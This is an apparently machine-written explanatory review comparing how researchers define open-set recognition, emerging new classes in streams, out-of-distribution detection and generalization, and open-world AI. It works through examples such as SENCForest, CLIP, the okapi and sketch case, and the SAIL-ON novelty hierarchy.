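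Jafarzadeh and colleagues also define a version without human labels. The system groups the rejected inputs and uses the groups as provisional labels, or *pseudo-labels*, for training. They add a *novelty manager*, which determines whether to discard or store an unfamiliar input and whether a group is good enough to learn from. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large image collection, systems with such a manager did significantly better than a simple combination of standard components. Without outside labels, though, the forester would get "new class 1" and would still have to find out which insect it was.

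### New classes in a stream

Zhou's laboratory studied the problem in data streams. Zhou notes that if all the inputs are available at once, including the ones to be classified, a system can draw a tight boundary around each known class and treat whatever falls outside as new. On a stream, the later inputs have not arrived yet. Mu, Ting and Zhou (2016), in *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes*, set four conditions for the hardest case: the system gets no correct labels after the initial training, must predict immediately for every input, cannot store data permanently, and must update quickly.

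Their method, SENCForest, starts with 100 decision trees, each built from a random sample of 200 training examples. At each branch, the program picks a random feature and a random cut-off, and splits the examples at that value. It repeats this until only a few examples are left in each final region, or *leaf*. An unusual example tends to end up alone after fewer cuts than one that resembles many others, so the number of cuts leading to a leaf, its path length, indicates how normal that region is. The program chooses a threshold automatically and treats leaves with shorter paths as anomalous.

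Cases of new diseases and odd cases of known ones both tend to land in anomalous leaves. To separate them, the program draws a ball around the training examples in each such leaf, centred on their average and just large enough to include them all. The program treats an input inside the ball as an odd case of a known class and any other input in the leaf as a new class. If a leaf contains training readings of 10, 12 and 14, the centre is 12 and the radius is 2, so a reading of 13.5 counts as an odd case of a known disease and a reading of 17 as a new disease.

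The same trees also classify. Each leaf records how many training examples of each class it received, and the tree predicts the leaf's most common class. The forest then takes a majority vote, with "new class" as one of the options. Inputs classified as new go into a buffer, which held 250 inputs in most of the experiments.

When the buffer is full, the program gives every input in it the same new label and updates the trees. It changes only the leaves that these inputs reach, either by adding to a leaf's counts or by replacing the leaf with a small subtree. The original training data are gone by then, so instead of retraining on them, the program represents the old classes with substitute points at the leaf's centre, as many as the leaf recorded.

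The update can change predictions for known classes, although Mu and colleagues say it doesn't because the stand-ins stay together in one new leaf. Real inputs are spread around the centre, so a cut can separate some of them from the stand-ins. If twenty buffered readings near 17 reach the leaf in the example, the program makes a random cut between 12 and 17. If the cut falls at 13, a later reading of 14 from the old disease ends up on the same side as the new disease. The majority vote reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out.

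### The assumption that new classes are more abnormal

The balls work only if new classes lie farther from the training data than the outliers of known classes do. Mu and colleagues consider this reasonable because the outliers come from the same distribution as the rest of the training data. But a pest that produces the same signals as blight will never reach the buffer, and blight in freak weather may fall outside the ball and look like a new disease. Zhou suggests transforming the features until the new class is separate from the known ones, but a developer without examples of the new class cannot check beforehand whether a transformation has achieved this.

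The assumption held well enough in the experiments. Mu and colleagues built streams from five data sets, starting with two known classes and adding one new class in each of two periods. SENCForest had the highest F1 score for detecting new classes on all five, even though the competing methods received correct labels at each update and it did not. Its lead was statistically significant except over one competing method on handwritten digits and another on forest cover types.

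Every class was equally common in these tests, so a third of the inputs in the first period came from the new class. A real pest would probably be rare at first. Suppose it affects one plot in 1,000, and the monitor detects every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other plots. A full buffer of 250 would then contain about 23 cases of pest damage and 227 false alarms, and the update would train the trees to treat all 250 as one new class.

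SENCForest also treats several new classes that emerge in the same period as one. Mu and colleagues report that it performs as well with two new classes per period as with one. They suggest clustering the buffer first if the difference between the classes matters, as it would for a forester with two pests that need different treatments.

### What Parmar's survey and Liu's group mean by "open-world"

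*Open-world Machine Learning* (Parmar, Chouhan and colleagues, 2021), which Zhou cites for the unseen-class sense of the term, is a survey that defines unseen classes as classes that were not available during training. This definition applies whether or not anyone had described the class, so it covers the six X-ray conditions as well as the unrecorded insect. Zhou is right that it includes both known and unknown classes.

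Zhou's distinction applies to the wording of the definition more than to the research that uses it, though the remark could suggest that much of this research is closed-environment work under another name. Parmar's later system deals with unknown classes. Parmar and Thakur describe a program that sorts customers' messages by purpose and then starts to receive questions about local events, which its training data did not include. *AI Autonomy* also cites the 2021 survey for novelty detection, in which the system has to detect by itself that something is new.

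Bing Liu, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI Autonomy*, uses "open-world learning" for a sequence of steps. On the University of Illinois Chicago's *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification* page, Liu lists three tasks:

1. Classify inputs from the classes seen in training, and reject inputs that belong to none of them.
2. Ask the user which new classes the rejected inputs contain, or discover these classes automatically from earlier knowledge.
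3. Learn the new classes incrementally, without retraining from scratch and without catastrophic forgetting.

Task 1 is open-set recognition. Together the three tasks come close to Bendale and Boult's definition, but they make human labels optional and add a condition on forgetting. However, the page also gives "open set recognition" and "open-world AI" as other names for the subject, and one passage uses "open-world learning" for task 1 alone. So if a method is said to succeed at open-world learning in Liu's sense, readers have to check whether it learned anything after deployment. According to *AI Autonomy*, most earlier work concentrated on detection, and only some researchers went on to study how to learn the new classes after people had labelled them.

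Liu separates rejection from traditional outlier detection, which usually searches a given data set for odd cases without using labels. Rejection happens during use, one input at a time, and the same classifier also has to label the inputs it accepts. SENCForest falls between the two, since its detector ignores the labels but works on new inputs as they arrive. *AI Autonomy* adds that an outlier may already be familiar, such as a chief executive's salary that everyone knows but that is far from those of the other employees.

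The same paper describes a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it sees a new guest, it asks for the guest's name, takes pictures and learns to recognise the person. The guest supplies the label, so no engineer is involved. The robot also has to work out whether the newcomer is a guest, a delivery worker or a dog, because it should respond differently to each and need not learn all of them. Liu and co-authors call this step *characterisation*. Bendale and Boult's definition has no such step, because every new class that the labelling process finds is added to the known ones.

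### Whether current systems join all the stages

In *OpenHAIV*, Xiang and colleagues (2025) criticise ordinary class-incremental learning as confined to a "closed environment", because researchers fix the number of phases and the number of new classes in each phase beforehand. (In Zhou's closed environment, by contrast, the classes don't change at all.) In their framework, a detector flags inputs from unknown classes, a clustering method groups them, and an incremental learner trains on the groups without human labels.

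Their own test is less open than this description. The model first learned 94 classes from labelled satellite and aerial images. It then received one unlabelled batch containing both known and unknown classes, and had to learn 95 more classes from it. K-Means, which Xiang and colleagues name as a typical clustering method, needs the number of groups as an input. A developer who doesn't know how many kinds of pest have arrived can only estimate that number.

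Accuracy was 91% after the first phase and between 29% and 51% after the second, depending on the methods used. Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the data that the detector passes on. That is probably part of the reason, as the best detector was right on only 64% of the unknown inputs. But on the same image collection they also found severe forgetting in ordinary class-incremental learning, where the new classes come with labels, so better detection alone might not restore the lost accuracy.

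In these results, a better score at one stage also did not always lead to higher final accuracy. The detector VIM did better than the detector MSP on both known inputs (93.5% against 91.2%) and unknown ones (60% against 55%). But when Xiang and colleagues combined each detector with the incremental learner iCaRL, the final accuracy was 34% with VIM and 50% with MSP. With the two other learners they tried, it was slightly higher with VIM.

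Parmar and Thakur's OpenCML combines the same stages for text. It rejects a message if no known class scores above 0.5, clusters the rejected messages, and names each cluster with keywords from the messages. It then trains on the new classes together with a small store of old examples. On a set of banking questions, accuracy fell from 90% with 14 classes to 42% with 20 when the store held 250 examples, and to 55% when it held 1,500. Some loss is natural with more classes to choose from, but the smaller drop with a larger store suggests that forgetting is part of the cause. Here too the experimenters set the number of classes for each of the four rounds.

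Other systems keep a human in the process. *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (Xie et al., 2025) looks for new classes when people can label only a limited number of images, and reports a trade-off between improving on known classes and discovering new ones. For example, a forester who can make only a hundred site visits has to divide them between doubtful cases of blight and plots unlike any on record.

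BOWLL also asks a human for labels, but first it discards inputs that are very unlike its training data. Kamath and colleagues include this filter because such inputs may be corrupted or irrelevant, like readings from a broken sensor. SENCForest treats such inputs as the best candidates for a new class. A strange new disease could therefore enter SENCForest's buffer, while BOWLL might discard it before the human expert sees it. Both systems can be called open-world learning despite this difference.

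Object detectors have to locate objects in an image as well as classify them. In *Semantic priors and virtual outlier synthesis enable parameter-efficient open-world object detection*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on four successive tasks, each with more known classes. They froze most of a pretrained network and trained less than 2% of its parameters, using artificial outliers to teach the detector where the known classes end. In the first task it found 64.7% of the unknown objects, compared with 26.3% for a frozen network without these additions.

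The gain came with low accuracy on known classes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the new detector scored 21.4 on them and the plain frozen network 21.9, so the additions lowered accuracy only slightly and most of the loss came from freezing the network. The size of that loss is unclear because the paper gives a comparable fully trained detector a score of 59.2 in a table and 29.5 in the text. The 64.7% measures only how many of the unknown objects the detector found, so it does not fall when the detector mistakes background for an unknown object.

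## Three meanings of out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than some reference, usually the training data. That alone doesn't determine what a system should do with the input, and researchers use the term for three different problems. In OOD detection, the system should reject the input, usually because its class is unknown. Much of the work on rejecting unknown classes goes by this name because images of a new class usually differ from the training images. In OOD generalization, the class is known and the system should still identify it. OOD learning is sometimes a loose name for both problems, but in one formal theory it also covers transfer learning, continual learning and several other fields.

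### When to answer and when to refuse

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses receives a pencil sketch of a dog and a photograph of an okapi, a relative of the giraffe. Both images are OOD with respect to the training photographs. The classifier should label the sketch "dog" but refuse to label the okapi, because an okapi is not a cat, dog or horse.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two independent kinds of change in the data. In semantic shift, new categories appear, as when a driving system encounters a bicycle for the first time. In covariate shift, only the look of the images changes, as when the system runs at night. A warning can be useful under covariate shift too, since accuracy may drop in the dark, but the system should still try to recognise the cars.

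Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, credit Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel with formally introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection" in 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method remains a standard baseline. The classifier gives each class $y_k$ a probability, and the detector compares the highest one with a threshold $\gamma$:

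$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{in-distribution} & \text{if } \max_k p(y_k \mid x) \geq \gamma, \\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues explain in *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), the method relies on classifiers being more confident about familiar inputs than about OOD ones. (It is the detector MSP in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. The letters stand for "maximum softmax probability".)

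Suppose the classifier gives the sketch 55% for dog, 30% for cat and 15% for horse, and gives the okapi 70% for horse, 20% for dog and 10% for cat. With a threshold of 60%, the detector rejects the sketch and accepts the okapi as a horse, so it is wrong both times. No other threshold gets both right, because the okapi has the higher top score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on the known classes.

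Researchers also measure the two tasks differently. For detection, they often set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass (called FPR95, where lower is better). For generalization, they report accuracy on the shifted inputs. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a system as strong on OOD data even if it fails at one of the tasks. Suppose a test contains 100 sketches of dogs and 100 photographs of okapis. A system that refuses all 200 images has a perfect detection score on the okapis but names none of the dogs, while one that never refuses might name 80 of the dogs but mislabels every okapi.

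The best detection method can also depend on the kind of shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two approaches on 14 pairs of English datasets. Methods that estimate how probable a text is were better at detecting changes in background features, such as style, while methods based on the classifier's confidence were better at detecting changes in meaning.

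Researchers disagree on whether the sketch should count as OOD in a detection test. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies treat all covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution and others treat all of them as OOD. Averly and Chao instead count a covariate-shifted input as OOD only if the deployed model misclassifies it, so the same sketch can be OOD for one classifier and not for another.

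In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) warn that apparent progress on OOD data may hold only in limited cases. They criticise the usual definition of OOD as a difference in distribution, and distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The sketch is probably from a transformed or related distribution, and the okapi from a complement distribution.

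### Sehwag's definition and Zhou's classification

Zhou cites Sehwag and colleagues for the use of "open-world machine learning" to mean learning with OOD data. Their preprint, however, contains two definitions of an OOD input. The introduction describes it as any input from a distribution different from the training and test distribution. The background section gives a stricter definition, which it attributes to earlier work on open-world machine learning. There, the inputs must come from a different distribution and their labels must not overlap with the training labels:

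$$P_X^{\text{out}} \neq P_X^{\text{in}} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{Y}_{\text{out}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}} = \emptyset.$$

For example, a classifier may be trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Handwritten digits and pictures of mushrooms or buildings are OOD for this classifier because CIFAR-10 has no such classes.

Under the stricter definition, OOD inputs are inputs from unseen classes, so the okapi is OOD and the sketch of a dog is not. A system that only has to reject such inputs performs open-set recognition. Zhou, however, lists unseen classes and OOD data as two separate senses of "open-world" and places OOD data under changing distributions. This placement fits the definition in the preprint's introduction but not the one in its background section.

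A new class does change the distribution of inputs, as Zhou's placement implies, but the placement suggests the wrong remedy. Zhou's approach to changing distributions assumes that recent data resemble current data, so a developer might retrain the animal classifier with more weight on recent photographs. The classifier would still have only three labels and would give the okapi one of them. Zhou's category of emerging new classes is closer, but it requires the system to learn the new class, which Sehwag and colleagues do not.

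A follow-up by four of the same researchers shows how closely the two senses are related. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) define open-world machine learning as a closed-world classifier combined with an OOD detector. For the term, they cite Geng and colleagues' survey of open-set recognition. They also ensure that the labels of their OOD images differ from the training labels. But they include images of random noise, which belong to no class, so their use of "OOD" is slightly wider than "unseen class".

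Other authors also disagree about whether OOD data must have different labels from the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues require separate label sets, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines the task as detecting inputs outside the training categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines OOD detection by difference from the training distribution, without a condition on labels.

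### Out-of-distribution learning as a general theory

Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, define OOD learning by how training relates to evaluation. Their definition of a learning task has these parts:

- The *query space* $\mathcal{X}$ contains the possible inputs, and the *action space* $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the possible outputs.
- A *hypothesis* $h: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ gives an output for each input, as a trained classifier does. The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains the hypotheses under consideration.
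- The *training data* $\mathbf{S}_n$ are $n$ samples from an unknown distribution $P_{\mathbf{S}_n}$.
- The *evaluation distribution* $P_{X,Y}$, also unknown, produces the inputs and correct outputs that decide how good the hypothesis is.
- The *risk* $R(h)$ is usually the average loss under the evaluation distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{P_{X,Y}}[\ell(h(X), Y)]$, where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong output.
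- A *learner* $f$, from a set $\mathcal{F}$, turns the data into a hypothesis, $\hat{h}_n = f(\mathbf{S}_n)$.

The task is to choose the learner with the smallest expected error:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathcal{E}_f(\mathbf{S}_n), \qquad \mathcal{E}_f(\mathbf{S}_n) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{S}_n \sim P_{\mathbf{S}_n}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim P_{X,Y}}\big[\ell(\hat{h}_n(X), Y)\big]\Big].$$

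In-distribution learning assumes that the training data come from the distribution used for evaluation. OOD learning drops this assumption. The definition does not require the training and evaluation distributions to have anything in common, although Geisa and colleagues note that a problem is solvable only if they do.

The general version allows several datasets and several tasks. Each task $t$ has its own evaluation distribution and risk, and a weight $w_t$ for its importance. With $k$ tasks, the learner has to minimise the weighted total

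$$w_1\mathcal{E}_1 + w_2\mathcal{E}_2 + \cdots + w_k\mathcal{E}_k,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the expected error on task $t$.

This covers transfer learning, which uses data from one source to do better on another, and multitask learning, which handles several tasks together. It also covers meta-learning, which prepares for tasks the learner has not yet seen, and continual and lifelong learning. Because inputs, outputs and risk may all differ between tasks, the formula can also express the changes Zhou describes in classes, features, distribution and objective.

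Geisa and colleagues introduce OOD learning as learning in which the two distributions differ, but they also call in-distribution learning a special case of it, so formally the category includes every learning problem. Their chart nevertheless lists streaming, online and reinforcement learning as in-distribution, so in this theory a problem is not OOD merely because its data arrive over time.

Whether a system should answer or refuse depends on the loss, so the theory alone cannot settle it. Suppose "unknown" is one of the possible outputs and every wrong response has a loss of 1, including a refusal to name a dog. On the 100 sketches and 100 okapis, the system that always refuses has an error of 50%, and the system that never refuses has an error of 60%. If sketches are nine times as common as okapis, the errors become 90% and 28%, so the ranking reverses even though neither system has changed.

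Geisa and colleagues also measure how much extra data help. *Learning efficiency* is the ratio $\mathcal{E}_A / \mathcal{E}_B$, where $\mathcal{E}_A$ and $\mathcal{E}_B$ are the learner's errors on the same task with datasets $A$ and $B$. Usually $B$ is $A$ plus additional data.

Suppose a forest monitor trained on a few winter readings has an error of 20% in winter, and adding thousands of summer readings lowers it to 16%. The learning efficiency is the first error divided by the second, or 1.25, so the summer data helped. If the error had risen to 25%, the value would be 0.8, which Geisa and colleagues call forgetting. They also prove how several notions of learnability relate to one another. A learning efficiency above 1 does not show that the monitor would refuse to classify an unknown disease.

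They place "open world learning" inside an extension of their framework, as a case where tasks arrive over time and the learner only sometimes knows which task it faces. Holder and colleagues instead treat OOD tasks as a special case of open-world AI.

### Out of which distribution?

A winter reading is OOD for a monitor trained in summer, but not for one trained on a whole year, so the term always needs a stated reference distribution. It also needs a stated alternative distribution from which the OOD inputs come. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) points out that any input outside the training distribution can count as OOD, which makes the set of possible OOD inputs infinite. Researchers therefore test a detector on a substitute dataset, and a detector that correctly flags images of house numbers as OOD may still miss other OOD images, such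 as photos of okapis.

A developer can at least look at the reference data when it is a small labelled dataset. This is much harder with a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned images. To classify an image, the user types some class names. CLIP turns the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers and picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the image's.

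CLIP did unusually well on sketches and other drawings, which researchers had long used as OOD tests for models trained on photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined how common such images are in web-scale training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled thousands of images by hand, trained programs to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches and paintings, and used these programs to sort LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the usual training set for older classifiers. When they trained CLIP only on photographs, it did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalization.

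*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy on sketches depends on the training images, across training sets of comparable size.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no added sketches | 30.1% |
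| The same, with sketches of classes that are not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| Photographs and other styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The other styles, which also included infographics and quick drawings, account for about 11 of the 25 points between the first and last rows. Whether this counts as OOD generalization depends on how finely the reference data is divided. Kempf and colleagues treat sketches as a separate style, which the model in the second row was not trained on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues group sketches with paintings and clip art in one domain, so by their standard that model had already been trained on the test domain.

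Partial exposure can even lower accuracy. When the added sketches showed other classes that were possible answers in the test, the model's accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than without sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to link sketches with those classes. A model that has seen sketches of cats but not of dogs might call any sketched animal a cat.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) raises a similar problem with a small language model trained to continue mathematical functions from examples. In one experiment, the model did well even on functions that had zero probability of appearing in its training. The proposed explanation is that these new functions were combinations of the training functions. They were OOD relative to the set of functions that could occur in training, but not relative to the set of all combinations of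 those functions.

### The user's list as the reference

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey that updates the earlier "generalized OOD detection" taxonomy, argues that the older definitions do not work for CLIP, whose training data may well include okapis. In CLIP-based detection, an image is therefore OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. Lu and colleagues likewise define "in-distribution" by the user's task, not the pretraining data.

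The okapi photograph is OOD if the user types "cat, dog, horse", but it becomes in-distribution if the user adds "okapi", even though the image and the model haven't changed. The definitions conflict on the six conditions in the X-ray competition, which are OOD by Sehwag's stricter definition because they have no training labels, but in-distribution by Miyai's because the organisers named them.

The new definition is practical, but it makes detection results harder to interpret. MCM, a simple method for CLIP, turns the similarities into probabilities over the user's class names and applies a threshold to the highest, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. NegLabel also compares the image with many unrelated class names from a large body of text. Lu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 44% for MCM and 25% for NegLabel, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones and four other collections as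 OOD data.

Part of such an improvement may come from CLIP recognising classes that were in its pretraining data. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this problem "OOD information leakage" and warn that it can inflate results. They recommend testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides or satellite pictures. They also note that in this literature a class often counts as "unknown" just because the method was given no images of it, even if it was given the class's name.

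*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining OOD separately for each stage of a language model's training. An input is OOD for stage $k$ if it is improbable under that stage's data distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$. For example, a programming request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the examples later used to teach the model to follow instructions. If the model fails, it probably has the knowledge but has misunderstood the request. Separate labels for each stage are more informative than a single label, but developers often keep pretraining data secret, so outsiders may be unable to check whether an input is OOD for pretraining.

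*OODBench* (2026) uses a scoring model to pick out OOD images for testing large vision-language models. The classes stay the same. All the tested models did significantly worse on the hard OOD images. However, a low score shows only that an image is unusual or difficult for the scoring model, and similar images may still have been in the tested models' training data.

*Contextures* (2025) argues that for such large models it is enough to study *subpopulation shift*, in which the proportions of familiar groups change, because developers rarely use a model on a completely new distribution without further training. Subpopulation shift describes CLIP and sketches well, since sketches were already a small part of CLIP's training data. It does not cover questions about events after training, which Wang and colleagues count among the central OOD problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)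 adds that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but fail when its goals or the form of the interaction change.

### Detection and generalization together

A deployed system may meet the sketch and the okapi on the same day without being told which is which. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, use "OOD learning" for handling both. They describe the unlabelled data that a system meets in use as a mixture:

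$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}.$$

If $\pi_c = 0.2$ and $\pi_s = 0.1$, 1,000 images would contain on average 700 ordinary photographs, 200 sketches of known animals and 100 unknown animals. The method selects a limited number of images, favouring those that would push the classifier's weights in an unusual direction, and people give each one a known class or mark it as unknown. The classifier then trains on the original data and the newly labelled images of known classes, while a separate detector learns to tell the original data from the images marked unknown. Accuracy on covariate-shifted CIFAR-10 images was 5.82% higher than with SCONE, an earlier method for the same mixture, and the average FPR95 was 15.16% lower.

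These two measures can miss an important failure. *Temp-SCONE* (2025), which extends this kind of joint method to shifts over time, defines them explicitly. Accuracy depends on the classifier's answers to covariate-shifted images, whether or not the detector would have refused them. The false positive rate counts only unknown classes that the detector accepts. If the classifier names every sketch correctly but the detector refuses them all, the system could therefore score perfectly on both measures even though its user would never see a label for any sketch.

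Miyai and colleagues call the combined task *full-spectrum OOD detection* and report a trade-off between detection and generalization in CLIP-based methods, which researchers often develop separately. They propose a harder version that also includes unknown classes in the new style:

| | Known animal | Unknown animal |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Dog: name it | Okapi: refuse |
| Sketch | Dog: name it | Okapi: refuse |

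If a test includes no sketches of okapis, a system could pass by accepting every sketch. One test in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) has the same gap, because it uses CIFAR-10 as the original data, corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the covariate shift and clean photographs of house numbers as the unknown classes. The method improved on its competitors in both tasks, but this test does not show whether the method would reject a corrupted house number.

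Miyai and colleagues also describe a stricter way to score models that answer questions about images. In *unsolvable problem detection*, the model gets an ordinary multiple-choice question and a version that it should decline, for example because the right option is missing. "Dual accuracy" counts a success only if the model answers the first correctly and declines the second. Two leading open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, completely failed to withhold an answer. In the animal example, a system would get credit only if it named the dog and declined to name the okapi.

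*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the type of shift instead of raising a single OOD flag, because different types need different remedies. A noisy image, for instance, may only need cleaning. Wang and colleagues go further by letting the system choose among several responses, such as searching for information, using a calculator or asking a person. A system that looked up unfamiliar animals might name the okapi after all. Wang and colleagues prove that access to such resources can only extend the set of inputs a system can handle. They concede that this result is tautological, and it does not show that a system will notice when it needs help.

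## Open-world AI: agents facing sudden change

Researchers in open-world AI study agents whose environment changes suddenly. Such an agent has to notice the problem before it can look for help, and it often has to keep working in the meantime. These researchers use "open world" more broadly than people who work on unseen classes or OOD inputs, because the change may affect anything the agent relies on, such as the strength of a current, the rules of a game or the habits of an opponent.

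Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, traces this broad sense to a 2008 address by Eric Horvitz, who saw the open world as complex and requiring sensing, learning and reasoning together. Much of the current vocabulary comes from SAIL-ON, a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. In its announcement of the programme, DARPA (2019), the US defence research agency, said it wanted machines to move beyond closed-world problems and cope with fluid, novel situations, such as an adversary's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain.

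### Langley's problem statement

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) describes an unmanned underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. It enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and strong currents drag it off course. Near a volcanic vent, new chemical reactions degrade its batteries. The designers foresaw none of this, and the vehicle has to adapt quickly enough to survive and continue its mission.

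Langley states the general problem in terms of what the agent starts with and what it has to find. It starts with:

- an architecture that lets it operate in a range of environments;
- expertise that gives acceptable performance in those environments;
- limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse.

It has to find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again.

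An agent's expertise may come from training or from rules that engineers wrote. An agent with handwritten rules has no training distribution, so nothing it encounters can be out-of-distribution in the usual sense, but its rules can still be wrong about the new region.

Langley divides the work among four elements. In the underwater vehicle, the *performance* element steers. The *monitoring* element compares observations with expectations and detects that the vehicle is veering right. The *diagnostic* element proposes causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them. The *repair* element then corrects the faulty part of the expertise, for example by adding the current to the model that controls steering. The diagnosis matters because a cross current stops affecting the vehicle once it leaves the current, while a misaligned propeller continues to affect it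 wherever it goes.

Like Zhou, Langley adds assumptions that make the problem solvable. He assumes that only some aspects of the environment change, so most of the old expertise remains useful. He also assumes that the changes are fairly stable and that the agent can update its expertise faster than the environment changes. A current that reversed every minute might change too fast for the vehicle to learn anything about it.

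### What Holder and colleagues include and leave out

Holder and colleagues, including Langley, keep most of this in their 2025 definition. Open-world AI concerns sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because the designers did not anticipate the conditions or the training data did not cover them. With limited time and experience, the agent must detect the change, characterise it (work out what kind of change it is) and accommodate it.

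The definition leaves out cases where an agent has enough time and experience to retrain from scratch or adapt over the long term. It also leaves out repairs by developers. For example, a company may collect data from its self-driving cars, retrain the driving model and send every car the new version. The cars may then handle a strange junction better, but none of them adapted to it by itself. Similarly, a forest monitor that engineers retrain every winter is not an open-world agent in this sense, though Zhou's definition of open-environment learning covers it.

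This definition does not fit very well with Holder and colleagues' view that OOD tasks and unseen classes are special cases of open-world AI. A classifier that rejects photographs of okapis in a fixed test has no time limit and never has to adapt. The test measures a skill that an open-world agent may need, but it is not a special case of the agent's problem.

Open-environment learning and open-world AI overlap, but neither contains the other. A case belongs to both if an unknown pest arrives suddenly and the monitor has to learn about it on its own within days. Slow drift in the sensor readings belongs only to open-environment learning. A sudden change in a game's rules belongs to open-world AI and is not among Zhou's four changes, although Zhou's definition leaves room for other factors.

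### Eight kinds of novelty

The SAIL-ON researchers sorted possible changes into a "novelty hierarchy". Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess.

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act with a purpose | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time over each move |
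| Relations | Static relationships between several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| Environment | Elements that don't depend on specific entities | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
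| Events | Series of changes that nobody directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Zhou's four changes correspond only partly to these types:

- **Classes.** New kinds of objects and agents resemble Zhou's emerging new classes. But a classifier has to give the new class a label, whereas the underwater vehicle can ignore what the kelp is called as long as it keeps its propellers clear.
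- **Features.** Langley includes distorted sonar and new blind spots among the possible changes. However, the formal version of the hierarchy, by Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, cannot express a change in what an agent observes. They give the example of a robot that loses its GPS signal, and the same limit rules out the failed sensors in Zhou's forest.
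- **Distribution.** A sudden shift can count. In one example, Molineaux and colleagues double the starting speed of the blocks in a simulation. A gradual shift from summer to autumn readings does not meet the requirement of sudden change.
- **Objective.** Zhou means the measure by which the user judges the model. In the hierarchy, "goals" mainly means the goals of other agents, although the chess example changes what both players need to do to win. A forester who announces that saving energy now comes first has changed the objective in Zhou's sense, but the change is not unannounced.

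The remaining types have no direct counterpart among Zhou's four changes, largely because Zhou writes mostly about models that predict. A forest monitor's prediction doesn't normally affect the next reading, but a chess player's move changes the board.

Despite the word "hierarchy", the order of types in the table is not a scale of difficulty, because by the end of the programme Holder and colleagues saw no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. An earlier SAIL-ON list of nine types included a tentative ranking, and Langley proposed testing whether agents recover more easily from new categories and attributes than from changed interactions and capabilities.

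### When a novelty makes no difference

An environment can change without affecting the agent's task. In Langley's example, a landscape changes colour while the agent's job is to collect objects. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such cases by defining novelty separately for the world, the observation and the agent.

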